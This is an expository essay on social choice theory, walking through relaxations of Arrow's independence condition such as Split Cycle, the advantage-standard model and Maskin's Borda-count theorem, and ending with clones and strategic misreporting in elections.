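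A weak dictator has less power than a dictator. Society may tie two alternatives when the weak dictator prefers one of them, but it never ranks the other one higher. For example, suppose society copies Ann's ranking, except that it ties her top two alternatives if everyone else prefers her second choice to her first. Ann is then a weak dictator but not a dictator. This rule satisfies Pareto but violates Arrow's independence. If Ann's top two are x and y, in that order, and everyone else prefers y to x, society ties them. If Ann then moves z to the top, society ranks x above y, although nobody has changed their order of x and y.

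Such a rule can't be anonymous, meaning that it can't treat people equally, because it gives one person a power that nobody else can also have. Holliday and Pacuit show this by supposing that Ann and Bob are both weak dictators, and that everyone prefers x to y, Ann prefers y to z, and Bob prefers z to x. Society must rank y at least as high as z because of Ann, and z at least as high as x because of Bob. By transitivity it must rank y at least as high as x, but by Pareto it must rank x above y, which is a contradiction.

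The case of three alternatives is different. If the number of people is odd and none of them is ever indifferent, society can follow the majority unless the majorities form a cycle, in which case all three alternatives tie. This rule always gives a ranking, treats all people alike and all alternatives alike, and never reverses a preference, since it ranks x above y only when a majority does. It also satisfies Pareto. If everyone prefers x to y, then everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, so there can't be majorities for both y over z and z over x. The majorities therefore don't form a cycle, and society ranks x above y.

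With four alternatives, it can be:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | x | y | z | w |
| Person 2 | z | w | x | y |
| Person 3 | w | x | y | z |

All three people prefer x to y. Majorities of two to one prefer y to z, z to w, and w to x, which completes a cycle. If society ties everything in the cycle, it ties x with y, which violates the Pareto condition.

Coban and Sanver propose accepting that failure. They weaken Pareto so that when everyone prefers x to y, society may tie them but must not prefer y. Many rules then satisfy weak independence, including some that treat all people alike and all alternatives alike. Coban and Sanver also show that a rule satisfies weak independence if and only if it can be built as follows. The rule starts from a method that satisfies Arrow's independence but may produce cycles, such as majority rule. It groups and ties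 alternatives that lie on a common cycle, then ranks the groups in the order that the original method gives, possibly with further ties between groups.

A rule has to relax both Pareto and full independence. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that dropping Pareto alone helps little. If a rule satisfies full independence and allows each alternative to rank at least as high as any other at some profile, then it has a dictator, has an inverse dictator whose preferences society always reverses, or ties all the alternatives at every profile.

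This escape is less attractive the more ties it creates. A rule that ties all alternatives at every profile satisfies both weakened conditions but is useless. For this reason, Coban and Sanver are cautious about their result. They leave open which method without a dictator needs the fewest added ties, but conjecture that it is majority rule. Even majority rule does badly in the table above, where it ties all four alternatives even though everyone prefers x to y.

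### Coherent IIA and Split Cycle

Weak independence permits a tie at any profile, whereas Holliday and Pacuit want to permit one only when there is a majority cycle. They also don't require a full social ranking. Their rules determine which candidates *defeat* which others, and the undefeated candidates win.

Their condition uses margins. If seven voters prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, then a beats b by a margin of 5. A margin graph has one point for each candidate and an arrow from each majority winner to the loser, labelled with the margin. Here is the condition, which they call *Coherent IIA*. Suppose x defeats y at one profile. Then x must also defeat y at any other profile that meets two requirements:

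- Each voter orders x and y as before.
- The new margin graph results from the old one by removing any number of candidates other than x and y (possibly none), and by removing any number of arrows, or lowering their margins, as long as the arrow between x and y stays as it was.

These changes can remove or weaken cycles but can't create them. So x still defeats y if the electorate's other preferences become more coherent, but may not if they become less coherent. Under Arrow's condition, x would still defeat y in both cases.

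*Split Cycle* is the rule that Holliday and Pacuit favour. For every majority cycle, find the smallest margin in it and mark that majority preference. When every cycle has been dealt with, discard all the marked preferences, and count the rest as defeats. Here are nine voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

Candidate a beats b by 7 to 2, a margin of 5. Candidate b beats c by 6 to 3, a margin of 3, and c beats a by 5 to 4, a margin of 1. Split Cycle discards the majority for c over a. Then a defeats b, b defeats c, and no candidate defeats a, so a wins.

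Split Cycle always produces at least one winner. If every candidate were defeated, we could trace the defeats back from one candidate to another until someone appeared twice, which would give a cycle of defeats. But every defeat is a majority preference, and Split Cycle discards the weakest preference in each majority cycle, so no cycle of defeats can remain.

Could a less cautious rule let c defeat a as well? Suppose it did. Lower the margin of a over b and the margin of b over c until both are 1, like the margin of c over a. Under Coherent IIA, c still defeats a. But now the three candidates are in exactly the same position, so a rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike must also let a defeat b and b defeat c, and nobody is left to win. Holliday and Pacuit turn this idea into a general proof. Besides Coherent IIA, equal treatment and the requirement that somebody always be undefeated,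 it needs three modest axioms:

- With two candidates, an extra supporter never costs a candidate a defeat of the other.
- Doubling the electorate, by giving each voter an exact copy, preserves every defeat.
- Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.

Split Cycle produces the most defeats of any rule that satisfies these axioms. Any other such rule produces only some of the same defeats, so it can leave more candidates tied for the win. One rule that also satisfies the axioms is the rule under which no candidate ever defeats another. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) reports that Ding and colleagues have since characterised Split Cycle completely.

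### Why the escape needs two changes

Split Cycle's defeats do not form a ranking. In the example, a defeats b and b defeats c, but a does not defeat c. Completing the ranking by placing a above c would violate even weak independence, as Holliday and Kelley (2022) show for a similar rule in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*. Suppose the two voters who rank b, c, a move c to the top. Now c beats both of the others by 5 to 4, so there is no cycle and c defeats a. Nobody has changed their order of a and c, yet the completed ranking has gone from a above c to c above a, a reversal that weak independence forbids.

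The problem is general, because Coherent IIA implies weak independence. Suppose x defeats y at some profile. By Coherent IIA, x still defeats y in the two-candidate election left when all other candidates are removed. If y defeated x at another profile with the same votes on x and y, then y would defeat x in that same two-candidate election, which is impossible. So by Baigent's theorem, when there are four or more candidates, any rule that satisfies Coherent IIA and Pareto and always produces a full ranking gives some voter a veto.

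Relaxing only the ranking requirement does not work either. Suppose a rule keeps Arrow's independence but requires only that defeats be *acyclic*, meaning that no chain of defeats leads back to its start. Suppose also that the rule treats candidates alike and that extra support never hurts a candidate. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that, for any division of the voters into no more groups than there are candidates, at least one group can veto any defeat that all of its members oppose.

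Condorcet's cycle shows why, if we replace its three people with groups. Only group 2 opposes A defeating B, only group 3 opposes B defeating C, and only group 1 opposes C defeating A. If no group had a veto, A would defeat B, B would defeat C, and C would defeat A, forming a cycle. If there are five candidates and the rule treats voters alike, the theorem implies that any fifth of the electorate has a veto. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, some individual has a veto.

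Split Cycle avoids both results by combining the two changes. It satisfies Pareto, treats voters and candidates alike, and gives nobody a veto, but it no longer gives society a ranking of all the alternatives. That may not matter much in an election, where the purpose is to choose a winner, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know how the losing alternatives compare.

### Advantages and standards

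Holliday and Kelley offer a general account of why a rule might violate independence in this restrained way. In their *advantage-standard model*, society prefers x to y exactly when the *advantage* of x over y exceeds a number called the *standard*. The advantage depends only on how people order x and y, while the standard depends only on the rest of the profile.

The advantage of y over x must be the negative of the advantage of x over y, and the standard must never be below zero. Majority rule fits the model, with the margin as the advantage and a standard of zero at every profile. More generally, every rule that satisfies Arrow's independence fits it with a constant standard. Holliday and Kelley think the mistake in independence is to insist on a constant standard. They compare the standard to the pass mark on an exam, which may depend on how the rest of the class did.

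Split Cycle fits the model too. To find the standard for a over b, look at each chain of majority preferences that leads from b back to a, and note the smallest margin in it. The standard is the largest of these numbers, or zero if there are no such chains. In the election with nine voters, there is one chain for each comparison:

| Comparison | Advantage | Chain leading back | Standard | Defeat? |
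|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 5 | b beats c by 3, c beats a by 1 | 1 | Yes |
| b over c | 3 | c beats a by 1, a beats b by 5 | 1 | Yes |
| c over a | 1 | a beats b by 5, b beats c by 3 | 3 | No |

The model rules out reversals because if x has a positive advantage over y, then y has a negative advantage over x, which can't exceed any permissible standard. So every rule that fits the model satisfies weak independence. The model also requires that the ways people might vote on x and y can be ordered by how strongly they favour x, and that this order stays the same whatever people think of the other alternatives. Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits the model exactly when it satisfies both weak independence and this ordering condition.

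The ordering can fail under a rule named after Charles Dodgson. The rule scores each candidate by the smallest number of swaps of adjacent candidates on people's ballots needed for that candidate to beat every other by a majority, and the lowest score wins. Holliday and Kelley describe elections with 43 voters in which the same change in the votes on x and z helps z against x in one setting and hurts z in another, depending on where people rank the other candidates. So the change does not consistently make the votes on x and z more favourable to either of them.

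Other rules fit the model but give up different parts of a full ranking. Under *covering*, which goes back to Donald Gillies in 1959, society prefers x to y if a majority does and every alternative that beats x also beats y. The standard is zero when the second condition holds, and otherwise it equals the number of voters, which no margin can exceed. Covering is transitive, satisfies Pareto and gives nobody a veto. It fails only two of Arrow's requirements, independence and completeness, the latter because it leaves some pairs unranked. Arrow defended completeness by arguing that society has to choose something. Holliday and Kelley reply that society can still choose any alternative to which it prefers nothing else.

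But covering often yields no preference between candidates. In the cycle with nine voters, it yields no social preferences, whereas Split Cycle yields two. With Split Cycle, however, the result can depend on how a group divides up its decision. Suppose the group first chooses between a and b, and then compares the winner with c. Candidate a defeats b, but neither a nor c defeats the other, so both remain. If the group considers all three at once, only a is undefeated. Arrow wanted social choice to be independent of the path in this sense, and covering meets this condition. Holliday and Kelley doubt that the condition is always reasonable. Once b is eliminated, the group no longer has to be fair to b's supporters, but a choice among all three has to take them into account.

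The advantage-standard model therefore doesn't select a rule. It leaves open how far a cycle should raise the standard, and covering and Split Cycle differ greatly on this. Under every rule in this family, x can't rank above y if a majority prefers y to x, whatever else is on the ballots. Suppose there are five candidates, one voter ranks x first and y last, and three voters rank y immediately above x. The Borda count puts x ahead of y by one point, because the single voter places three candidates between them. Holliday and Pacuit consider such a result a mistake, and note that the voter may have put those candidates there strategically. Someone who thinks those three candidates are evidence of a strong preference will see the result as a reason to relax independence in another direction.

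## Letting the gap between ranks count

Someone who treats the alternatives ranked between x and y as evidence of a strong preference needs a condition that lets an aggregation rule count them, such as Maskin's modified independence.

### Modified independence

Let gᵢ(x, y) be the number of places by which person i ranks x above y, with a minus sign if i ranks y above x. If someone's ranking is x, z, y, their gap for x over y is 2. Like Arrow's condition, modified independence links two profiles:

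*Modified independence (MIIA)*: if gᵢ(x, y) = gᵢ′(x, y) for every person i, then R and R′ agree on {x, y}.

Arrow's independence can be relaxed so that the social ranking of x and y depends only on the gap between their ranks in each person's ordering, counted as negative when y is ranked higher. Any rule that satisfies Arrow's independence also satisfies this condition, because the gap determines which of the two a person ranks higher. The Borda count satisfies it because x's lead over y in Borda score is the sum of everyone's gaps.

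The Borda count cannot cycle, but most other ways of using the gaps can. In Condorcet's example, two people rank A one place above B, and one person ranks B two places above A. If a two-place gap counts 1.5 times as much as a one-place gap, A beats B by 2 to 1.5, and B beats C and C beats A by the same score. If it counts three times as much, the cycle reverses, and only a weight of two produces a tie.

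The mathematician Donald Saari had earlier argued for using more of each ranking. In *Connecting and resolving Sen's and Arrow's theorems*, Saari (1998) attributed Arrow's impossibility to independence preventing a rule from using the transitivity of people's preferences. With Condorcet's three people, majority rule counts two votes for A over B, two for B over C and two for C over A. It would count the same votes if two people had the cyclic preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, and the third had the reverse. Saari argues that a cycle is the fair result for this second electorate. Majority rule cannot distinguish the two electorates, so it produces the cycle for both.

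His remedy was to let the social comparison of two alternatives depend on how people rank every pair that includes either of them, which allows the Borda count. But those rankings determine the exact ranks of both alternatives, so the remedy would also allow plurality rule. Modified independence excludes plurality rule by letting the comparison depend only on the gap between the two ranks.

### The same order with a different gap

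Maskin illustrates the condition with two more scenarios. He gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Each score is one point higher than in the earlier tables, which doesn't change any comparison.

| | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of voters | x, z, y | x, y, z |
| 55% of voters | y, x, z | y, x, z |
| Points for x, per 100 voters | 245 | 245 |
| Points for y | 210 | 255 |
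| Points for z | 145 | 100 |

No voter changes the order of x and y between scenarios 3 and 4, yet the Borda count ranks x first in scenario 3 and y first in scenario 4. In scenario 3, 45 voters each rank x two places above y, which gives x a 90-point advantage, while the other voters give y a 55-point advantage. In scenario 4, the same 45 voters rank x only one place above y, so the advantage they give x falls to 45 points, which is less than y's 55.

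Independence forbids this reversal, but the argument about spoilers doesn't justify forbidding it here, because z is nobody's first choice in either scenario and so takes no first-place votes from y. The evidence about how much the 45% care does change, because z is no longer ranked between x and y.

Modified independence permits the reversal but does not require it, since majority rule also satisfies the condition and puts y above x in both scenarios. Anyone who thinks that 55% should always prevail over 45% in a choice between two alternatives will think the Borda count's result in scenario 3 is wrong. The case for x in that scenario therefore depends on how good the evidence from ranks is.

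### From ranks to intensity

Maskin derives this evidence from an assumption about what an outside observer knows. The observer sees one person's ranking of x, y and z, but not the utilities behind it, which measure how strongly the person feels. The observer treats those utilities as drawn at random from an unknown joint distribution. Maskin assumes this distribution is *exchangeable*, meaning that it stays the same if the labels x, y and z are swapped. The observer therefore has no prior reason to distinguish between the alternatives.

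Suppose the person prefers x to y. Call the three utilities high, middle and low, whichever alternatives they belong to. There are three possible positions for z:

| Ranking | Utility difference between x and y | If the utilities are 10, 6 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | high − low | 10 |
| x, y, z | high − middle | 4 |
| z, x, y | middle − low | 6 |

For any given three utilities, the difference is largest when z is in between. The observer does not know the utilities, but exchangeability implies that learning the order of the labels reveals nothing about them. The average of high minus low therefore covers the same possible utilities, with the same probabilities, as the other two averages, and it has to be larger than either. This gives Maskin's inequality:

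The expected difference in utility between x and y is larger when z ranks between them than when it does not: E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given that z is between x and y ] > E[ |u(x) − u(y)| given that z is not between them ].

High minus low is the sum of the other two differences, so its expected value is twice their average. With three alternatives, the Borda count's two-to-one weighting therefore has some justification as an average. But the observer cannot tell whether the gap between first and second place is larger or smaller than the gap between second and third. If everyone's utilities were 10, 1 and 0 in some order, the preference for first over second would be nine times as strong as the preference for second over third, but the Borda count would weight them equally.

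With four alternatives, even a longer gap in rank can reflect a weaker preference. If the utilities are 10, 1, 0.5 and 0, the one-place gap from first to second is a utility difference of 9, and the two-place gap from second to fourth is a difference of 1. Modified independence does not allow a rule to use where in the ranking a gap occurs, so the rule cannot correct for this even when someone knows a correction is needed.

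### When the observer knows something about z

Exchangeability fails when the observer has information about particular alternatives. Suppose a village must choose between a road, a bridge and no project. Everyone measures utility from the present situation, so no project is worth 0 to each of them, and we assume that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. Half the villagers live by the river and half live elsewhere:

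| | Road (x) | Bridge (y) | No project (z) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives by the river | 2 | 10 | 0 | y, x, z |
| Lives elsewhere | 1 | −1 | 0 | x, z, y |

The people who live elsewhere rank z between x and y, and for them the utilities of x and y differ by only 2. The people by the river rank z last, and for them the difference is 8. This reverses Maskin's inequality. With one villager of each kind, the road wins the Borda count by 3 points to 2, although its total utility is 3 and the bridge's is 9.

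Maskin anticipates cases like this by noting that a society often chooses its rule well before it knows which alternatives will come up. It can't yet know whether x, y or z will be the status quo, and every assignment of the labels is equally likely. If we shuffle the labels in the village example, a two-place gap stands for an average difference of (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, and a one-place gap for (8 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3. The inequality holds again, with the two-to-one ratio.

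This is a good defence of a rule in a constitution, which must handle many unforeseen decisions. The defence is weaker when the alternatives are known and one is obviously unlike the others. An economist who compares policies usually knows which one is the status quo and has no reason to ignore that. But a rule that used this knowledge would treat the alternatives unequally, which Maskin's theorem rules out by assumption.

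### Maskin's theorem

Maskin proves that a social welfare function satisfies the seven conditions below if and only if it is the Borda count. For each condition, the last column gives a rule that violates that condition but satisfies the other six when there are three alternatives, so none of the seven is redundant.

| Condition | Requirement | What survives without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a social ranking for every profile of individual rankings without ties. | Majority rule |
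| Modified independence | The social comparison of x and y depends only on each person's gap between them. | Instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | If people exchange rankings with each other, the social ranking stays the same. | A Borda count in which some people's points weigh more |
| Neutrality | If the alternatives exchange names in everyone's ranking, they do so in the social ranking too. | A Borda count with a bonus for one alternative |
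| Positive responsiveness | If x rises relative to y in people's rankings, it does not fall relative to y socially. If x and y were tied and some share of people switch to preferring x, then x moves ahead. | A rule that always ties everything |
| Ranking consistency | If several separate groups have the same social ranking, without ties, its top alternative is also top when the groups merge. | Gendler's rule, described below |
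| Continuity | If x ranks at least as high as y at a series of profiles that approach a limit, it also does at the limit. | The Borda count with one tie broken |

Maskin doesn't list Arrow's Pareto and no-dictator conditions because they follow from the others. He states positive responsiveness only for profiles in which everyone ranks x or y first, so that plurality rule and runoffs satisfy it too. Modified independence then extends it to all profiles, since moving x, y and everything between them to the top of a ranking leaves the gap between x and y unchanged.

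Ranking consistency applies only when the groups agree on the entire ranking, so it is much weaker than the condition in H. Peyton Young's 1974 characterisation of the Borda count. Under Young's condition, an alternative that comes top in each group, alone or tied, must come top in the merged group, whatever happens lower down. Young showed in 1975 that this condition, together with unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, leaves only rules that award points for ranks. Instant-runoff voting satisfies ranking consistency, as do many rules that always elect a candidate who beats every other by a majority. Maskin says he knows of no rule in use that violates it. His earlier, similar characterisation, in a 2020 paper, required votes to be counted linearly, which brings the assumptions much closer to the conclusion.

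The theorem assumes a *continuum* of voters, one for each point on the line from 0 to 1. A profile then specifies what share of the electorate has each ranking, and a single person's share is zero. This idealisation guarantees ties. If x leads y at one profile and trails at another, shifting the shares gradually from one to the other must, by continuity, produce a tie along the way. The proof works by locating those ties.

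### The proof for Condorcet's rankings

A special case shows the main idea. Suppose there are three alternatives, and people may rank them only as x, y, z; y, z, x; or z, x, y. Initially, one third of the electorate holds each ranking.

Suppose society prefers x to y. If we rename x as y, y as z, and z as x, then by neutrality society prefers y to z in the renamed profile. The renaming turns each of the three rankings into another of the three, and each still belongs to one third of the people. By anonymity, the social ranking is therefore the same in both profiles, so society also prefers y to z in the original. Renaming once more shows that it prefers z to x. These three preferences form a cycle, which a social ranking cannot contain. The same argument rules out a preference for y over x, so the two must tie.

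The rankings x, y, z and z, x, y both put x one place above y, so by modified independence it doesn't matter how the two thirds of the electorate who prefer x to y divide between them. The tie holds whenever exactly two thirds prefer x to y. By positive responsiveness, x ranks above y if more than two thirds prefer x, and y ranks above x if fewer do.

The Borda count takes the gap between ranks into account. If a share p of the electorate ranks x one place above y and everyone else ranks y two places above x, then x outscores y when p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3. Majority rule sets the threshold at one half, which is why it can cycle.

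On this domain, nobody can change the gap between x and y in their ranking without also changing the order of x and y, so Arrow's independence and modified independence are equivalent. The Borda count therefore satisfies Arrow's original condition here. It violates that condition only when the domain allows rankings that put x and y in the same order with different gaps.

For all six rankings of three alternatives, Maskin shows that any profile at which x and y have equal Borda scores is equivalent, as far as those two are concerned, to a mixture of four kinds of group:

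- Half rank x two places above y, and half rank y two places above x.
- Half rank x one place above y, and half rank y one place above x.
- Two thirds rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x.
- Two thirds rank y one place above x, and one third rank x two places above y.

Swapping the names of x and y shows that they tie in the groups that split in half. The argument about Condorcet's rankings shows the same for the groups that split into thirds. Maskin then uses ranking consistency to show that x and y still tie when the groups merge. Ranking consistency doesn't cover tied rankings, so he tilts each group very slightly towards x, which gives every group the social ranking x, y, z. Then x comes first in the merged electorate. Tilting the groups slightly the other way puts y first. As both tilts shrink to zero, continuity implies that x and y tie. Positive responsiveness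 then determines the outcome at every profile where the Borda scores differ.

### Gendler's rules for three candidates

With three candidates, the theorem fails without ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules that satisfy modified independence, unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and positive responsiveness but sometimes reverse the Borda ranking.

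The construction divides the six rankings of x, y and z into two families. One contains xyz, yzx and zxy, each of which becomes the next when its top candidate moves to the bottom. The other contains xzy, zyx and yxz. The rule multiplies each voter's Borda points by a constant plus the share of the electorate whose rankings are in the same family as the voter's, so voters in the larger family count for slightly more.

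This uses only the gap between two candidates. Every voter in the family containing the ranking x, y, z puts x either one place above y or two places below, while every voter in the other family puts x either two places above y or one place below. We can therefore work out the size of each family from the gaps between x and y, without being told where z stands.

Gendler gives an example with 31 voters and a constant of 2. Nineteen voters rank x one place above y, eight rank y two places above x, and four rank y one place above x. The Borda count puts y ahead by 20 points to 19. The groups of 19 and 8 belong to the same family, in which x leads by 3 points. The other four voters form a second family, in which y leads by 4. The weights are 2 + 27/31 for the larger family and 2 + 4/31 for the smaller, a ratio of 89 to 66. Weighting the leads in that ratio gives x 3 × 89 = 267 points and y 4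 × 66 = 264, so x wins narrowly.

Maskin cites a version with a constant of 6. The following two groups of 64 voters show how it violates ranking consistency:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| y, z, x | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| x, z, y | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| y, x, z | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Weight of the family of x, y, z | 6.84 | 6.16 | 6.50 |
| Weight of the family of x, z, y | 6.16 | 6.84 | 6.50 |
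| Weighted lead of x over y | 0.03 | 0.06 | −19.50 |
| Social ranking | x, y, z | x, y, z | y, x, z |

In each group, y has slightly more ordinary Borda points than x, but x leads in the larger family, and that family's extra weight is just enough to put x first. Although the two groups have identical rankings, merging them makes the two families the same size, so the extra weight disappears and y comes first.

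Apart from this inconsistency, it is hard to see why anyone would want a voter's influence to grow with the number of people whose rankings are rotations of their own. Still, the example shows that modified independence and equal treatment are not enough to single out the Borda count when there are three candidates.

### Four or more candidates

The exceptions disappear when there are four or more candidates. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that, with a finite number of voters, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda count, the reversed Borda count, and the rule that ties all candidates. Adding Pareto leaves only the Borda count. This answers, for four or more candidates, a question that Maskin had left open. With a continuum of voters, the same five conditions also leave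 only the Borda count, so ranking consistency and continuity are unnecessary.

Gendler's method is to chain comparisons together. If x ties with y and y ties with z, then x must tie with z, and each voter's gap for x over z is the sum of the other two gaps. A few known ties therefore generate many new ones. Four voters are enough to show how such a chain fixes the value of a long gap:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
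|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | x | w | y | z |
| Person 2 | y | z | x | w |
| Person 3 | z | x | w | y |
| Person 4 | y | z | x | w |

Suppose two of four people rank x two places above y and the other two rank y two places above x, so x and y tie by symmetry. One person ranks x three places above z, while the other three rank z one place above x. Another person ranks z three places above y, while the other three rank y one place above z.

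Suppose a single three-place preference outweighed three one-place preferences. Then x would rank above z and z above y, so x would rank above y, although they tie. If the three one-place preferences outweighed the three-place preference, y would rank above z and z above x, which also contradicts the tie. So one three-place preference must exactly balance three one-place preferences. The equal steps between points therefore follow from treating people and alternatives equally, using only the gaps, and always producing a transitive ranking, without being assumed at the start.

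### Comparing one person's gap with another's

In the Borda count, one person's preference for x over y by two places exactly cancels two other people's preferences for y over x by one place each. This raises Arrow's doubts about comparing utilities between people. Nitzan and Nitzan note in *Balancing Democracy* that rules of this kind assume that utilities can be derived from ranks alone, in a particular, arbitrary form, and that everyone has the same utilities for the same ranks.

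Maskin accepts that the Borda count compares people in this way. He replies that no single axiom in his theorem refers to such comparisons, and that they arise only when the axioms apply together. The four-voter example supports him, because it derives the three-to-one rate from a contradiction without assuming anything about how strongly people feel.

But this explains where the exchange rate comes from without showing that it is accurate. Even if Ann cares ten times as much as Bob about every difference between the alternatives, anonymity requires a rule to give their rankings equal weight. That may be the fairest default when rankings are the only information, but it is a decision about how to treat people and doesn't show how strongly they feel. Majority rule rests on a similar decision, because one person's preference for x cancels another's preference for y, however much stronger one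 of them is. The Borda count adds a rate of exchange between gaps of different lengths.

Someone who rejects this exchange rate has to give up one of the assumptions that produce it. They could keep Arrow's independence condition and accept a dictator, treat people or alternatives unequally, or stop requiring a complete and transitive social ranking, as Split Cycle does. They could also let the comparison depend on more than the gap between ranks. Plurality rule does this and avoids the rate, but it allows spoilers again.

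Even if the comparison between people is acceptable, the Borda count has the drawback that it sometimes overrules majorities. Nitzan and Nitzan try to weigh this against majority rule's neglect of intensity by examining pairs on which the two rules disagree. They measure the loss from using the Borda count as the overruled majority's lead divided by its size, and the loss from using majority rule as the losing alternative's lead in Borda points divided by its total points. Averaging over possible profiles and pairs, they find that the loss is smaller under majority rule.

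In scenario 3, however, which rule does better on their measure depends on how many points each rank gets. The Borda count overrules 55 people in favour of 45, a loss of 10/55, or 18%. With Nitzan and Nitzan's 2, 1 and 0 points for the three ranks, majority rule forgoes a lead of 35 points out of 145, or 24%, so the Borda count has the smaller loss. With Maskin's 3, 2 and 1 points, the same lead is 35 out of 245, or 14%, so majority rule has the smaller loss. Adding a point to every rank changes neither anybody's preferences nor the Borda ranking, so it should not change which rule is better. The averages are therefore weak evidence for preferring majority rule.

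### Ties in individual rankings

Arrow's framework allows people to be indifferent between alternatives, but Maskin's theorem and Gendler's results do not. The natural way to extend the Borda count to ties is to split the points equally among the tied alternatives. If someone ranks x first and finds y and z equally good, x gets 2 points and y and z get half a point each.

Modified independence needs some adjustment to accommodate this. That person and someone who ranks x, y, z without ties both prefer x to y and place nothing between them, so a condition that counts the alternatives in between treats the two people alike. Yet x leads y by 1.5 points in the ranking with the tie and by 1 point in the ranking without it. A condition that permits split points must let the comparison of x and y depend on which alternatives are tied with either of them, as well as on which lie between them.

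Maskin conjectures that his axioms, with modified independence suitably adjusted, still single out the Borda count with split points. He reports that Jeremiah Kim proved this for three alternatives in a 2023 Harvard undergraduate thesis, but he leaves the conjecture open for more than three. The open case matters in practice because people are less likely to have a strict preference between every two alternatives when the list is longer.

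## Added alternatives and misreported rankings

If a rule counts the alternatives that people rank between x and y, anyone who can put alternatives there can influence the result. An example with five people and three alternatives is enough to show this, using the Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place.

| | First set of ballots | Second set of ballots |
|---|---|---|
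| Three people | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| Two people | y, x, z | y, z, x |
| Points for x | 8 | 6 |
| Points for y | 7 | 7 |
| Points for z | 0 | 2 |

Alternative x wins on the first set of ballots and y wins on the second, although each of the five people ranks x and y in the same order on both.

The second set may exist because z is a clone of y, so similar that everybody ranks the two next to each other. Without z, x beats y by three votes to two. If y's supporters nominate z, y wins. Alternatively, the two people may have lied. They really rank y, x, z, but they report y, z, x to take points away from x. Or they may sincerely rank x last, in which case y's larger lead on their ballots is the evidence of strong preference that Maskin wants to count. The ballots are identical in all three cases, so no rule that uses only ballots can treat them differently.

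Modified independence permits the reversal because z rises to second place on two ballots, between y and x, which widens the gap between y and x from one place to two. It still excludes spoilers in Maskin's sense, because an alternative that rises from last place to first does not change the gap between the other two.

### Clones

Under plurality rule, a candidate can hurt a similar one by splitting the vote. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. He and Dunne received 182,442 votes between them, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

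The Borda count can reward a candidate for having a clone. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), candidate a beats candidate b by 62 points to 38. After a clone of b enters and every voter ranks it just below b, b beats a by 138 to 124.

More clones have a larger effect. Suppose A people prefer x to y, B people prefer y to x, and y's supporters add Q clones that everyone ranks just below y. Each of the A people still ranks x one place above y, but each of the B people now ranks y Q + 1 places above x. So y beats x if B(Q + 1) is greater than A. Even if only one person in a hundred prefers y, 99 clones are enough for y to beat x. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) uses the same reasoning for elections with several rivals. With enough clones, a candidate can win unless some rival ranks above it on every ballot.

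This works because everyone agrees that the clones are slightly worse than the original. Suppose instead that 60 of 100 people prefer x to both y and z, the other 40 prefer both to x, and each group is evenly split on whether y or z is better. Then x wins with 120 points, while y and z get 90 each. A slightly inferior copy is therefore more useful to y's supporters than an equally good one. Such copies are easy to produce when the alternatives are drafts of a text or AI responses.

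In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition that excludes these effects. A set of clones is a group of two or more candidates such that no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. *Independence of clones* has two requirements for what happens when one clone leaves the election:

- The same non-clones win as before.
- One of the remaining clones wins if and only if one of the clones won before.

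Holliday and Pacuit point out that nobody can even state this condition in Arrow's framework, where the set of candidates never changes.

Instant-runoff voting satisfies independence of clones, because when a clone drops out, its votes pass to another clone. *Split Cycle* (2020) proves that the Split Cycle rule does too. Schulze's rule also satisfies the condition. It compares two candidates by the strongest chain of majority preferences leading from each to the other. Ranked Pairs, Tideman's own rule, accepts majority preferences in order of their margins and skips any that would complete a cycle. Its original version fails the condition when margins tie. Tideman and Thomas Zavist repaired it in 1989 by letting one voter's ranking break ties, but the repaired rule does not treat voters equally. Berker and colleagues note that the rule can treat voters equally and keep independence of clones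 if it elects every candidate who wins under some choice of tie-breaking voter.

No rule satisfies both Maskin's conditions and independence of clones, because only the Borda count meets Maskin's conditions and it is not independent of clones.

Berker and colleagues show how to modify almost any rule so that it treats each set of clones as a single candidate, finds the winning set, and then applies the original rule within that set. With y and z merged, the Borda count elects x in the five-person example. But this protection fails if even one voter ranks another candidate between the clones. If one of x's three supporters reports z, x, y instead, y and z no longer count as clones. The ordinary Borda count applies again, and y wins with 6 points to 5 for x and 4 for z.

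Perfect clones are rare in large elections. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) found none in 1,070 local elections in Scotland, even though parties often ran several candidates. It did find them in 36.5% of the profiles from 2,581 small deliberations, in which five people ranked four statements that an AI system had written to summarise the group's views.

Delemazure also looked at approximate clones, which are pairs of candidates that at most a fifth of the voters separate by ranking another candidate between them. The table shows the share of these pairs for which removing one of the two candidates leaves the result essentially unchanged.

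| Rule | Deliberations | Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 83% | 94% |
| Plurality rule | 73% | 84% |
| Borda count | 71% | 84% |

So rules that are immune to perfect clones also do better with approximate ones, but they don't eliminate the problem, and no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can. Suppose ten voters rank a, b, c, ten rank c, b, a, and one ranks a, c, b. Then b and c are perfect clones, and a and b are adjacent on all but one ballot.

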